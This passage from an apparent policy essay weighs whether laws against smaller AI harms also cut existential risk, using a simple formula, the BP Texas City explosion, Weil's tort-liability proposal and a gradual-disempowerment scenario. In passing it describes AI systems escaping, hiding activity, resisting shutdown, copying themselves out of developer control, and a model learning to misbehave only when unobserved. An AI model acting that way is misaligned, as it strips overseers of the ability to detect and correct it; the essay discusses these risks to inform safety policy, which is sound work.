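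Yet the letter doesn't ask Congress to define existential risk, and consumer groups would support its demands, such as independent testing, for reasons unrelated to extinction. The organizations that use the strongest language about the danger still chose demands that a wide coalition could agree on.

### Can smaller harms stand in for larger ones?

The best defence of leaving out extinction and disempowerment is that a law can reduce existential risk without naming it, because many smaller harms have the same causes. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen that would kill sixty people will probably refuse to help with one that could kill everyone. Better security against theft of a model also makes it harder for the model to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

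How well this works depends on how many causes the small and large harms share. If precautions remove a fraction e of the danger from the shared causes, and those causes account for a fraction s of the larger risk, the larger risk falls by

s × e

Suppose precautions eliminate 80% of the risk from the causes they address. If 90% of the risk of an extinction-level plague comes from causes that a smaller attack would share, the precautions reduce that risk by 72%. If only 25% of the risk of an AI takeover comes from causes that also produce casualties, they reduce that risk by 20%.

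Industrial accidents show that s can be lower than people assume. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. An independent panel later concluded that this was a mistake. Measures that stop workers from slipping on stairs do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, and a good record on small accidents can make managers less alert to the risk of large ones.

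Weil acknowledged a version of this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his 2024 summary of the proposal. He agreed that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate near misses "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". For example, a developer could train a model on every case in which it had misbehaved until the misbehaviour stopped appearing. The model might have become safer, or it might have learned to misbehave only when nobody would notice. Weil would base punitive damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one, but a jury would find that very difficult to judge.

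Casualties are an especially poor proxy for loss of control. The events that most resemble a permanent takeover are temporary losses of control, in which a system escapes, hides its activity or resists shutdown, and these may hurt nobody. The attack on Hugging Face was one such event, and it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A law can still use smaller events to guard against a takeover, but it has to choose them for their similarity to a takeover, whether or not anyone is injured. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report any loss of control does this, as do the self-replication tests that some proposals would require.

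Precautions against one danger can also increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that keeping powerful models in a few hands would make them harder for terrorists to obtain, but would concentrate power. A government that did this could prevent many attacks with fifty casualties while making it easier for a small group to take over permanently. Publishing the models would have the opposite effects.

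Gradual disempowerment has even less in common with accidents. Weil accepts that liability can't realistically address harm to social structures or harm that comes through very long chains of causes. Safer models might also make this kind of harm more likely. In the fifteen-year scenario, banks and government departments replace their staff because the AI agents make fewer mistakes. Frequent accidents would have slowed that replacement, so a law that prevented every accident would have removed one of the main reasons to keep people in charge.
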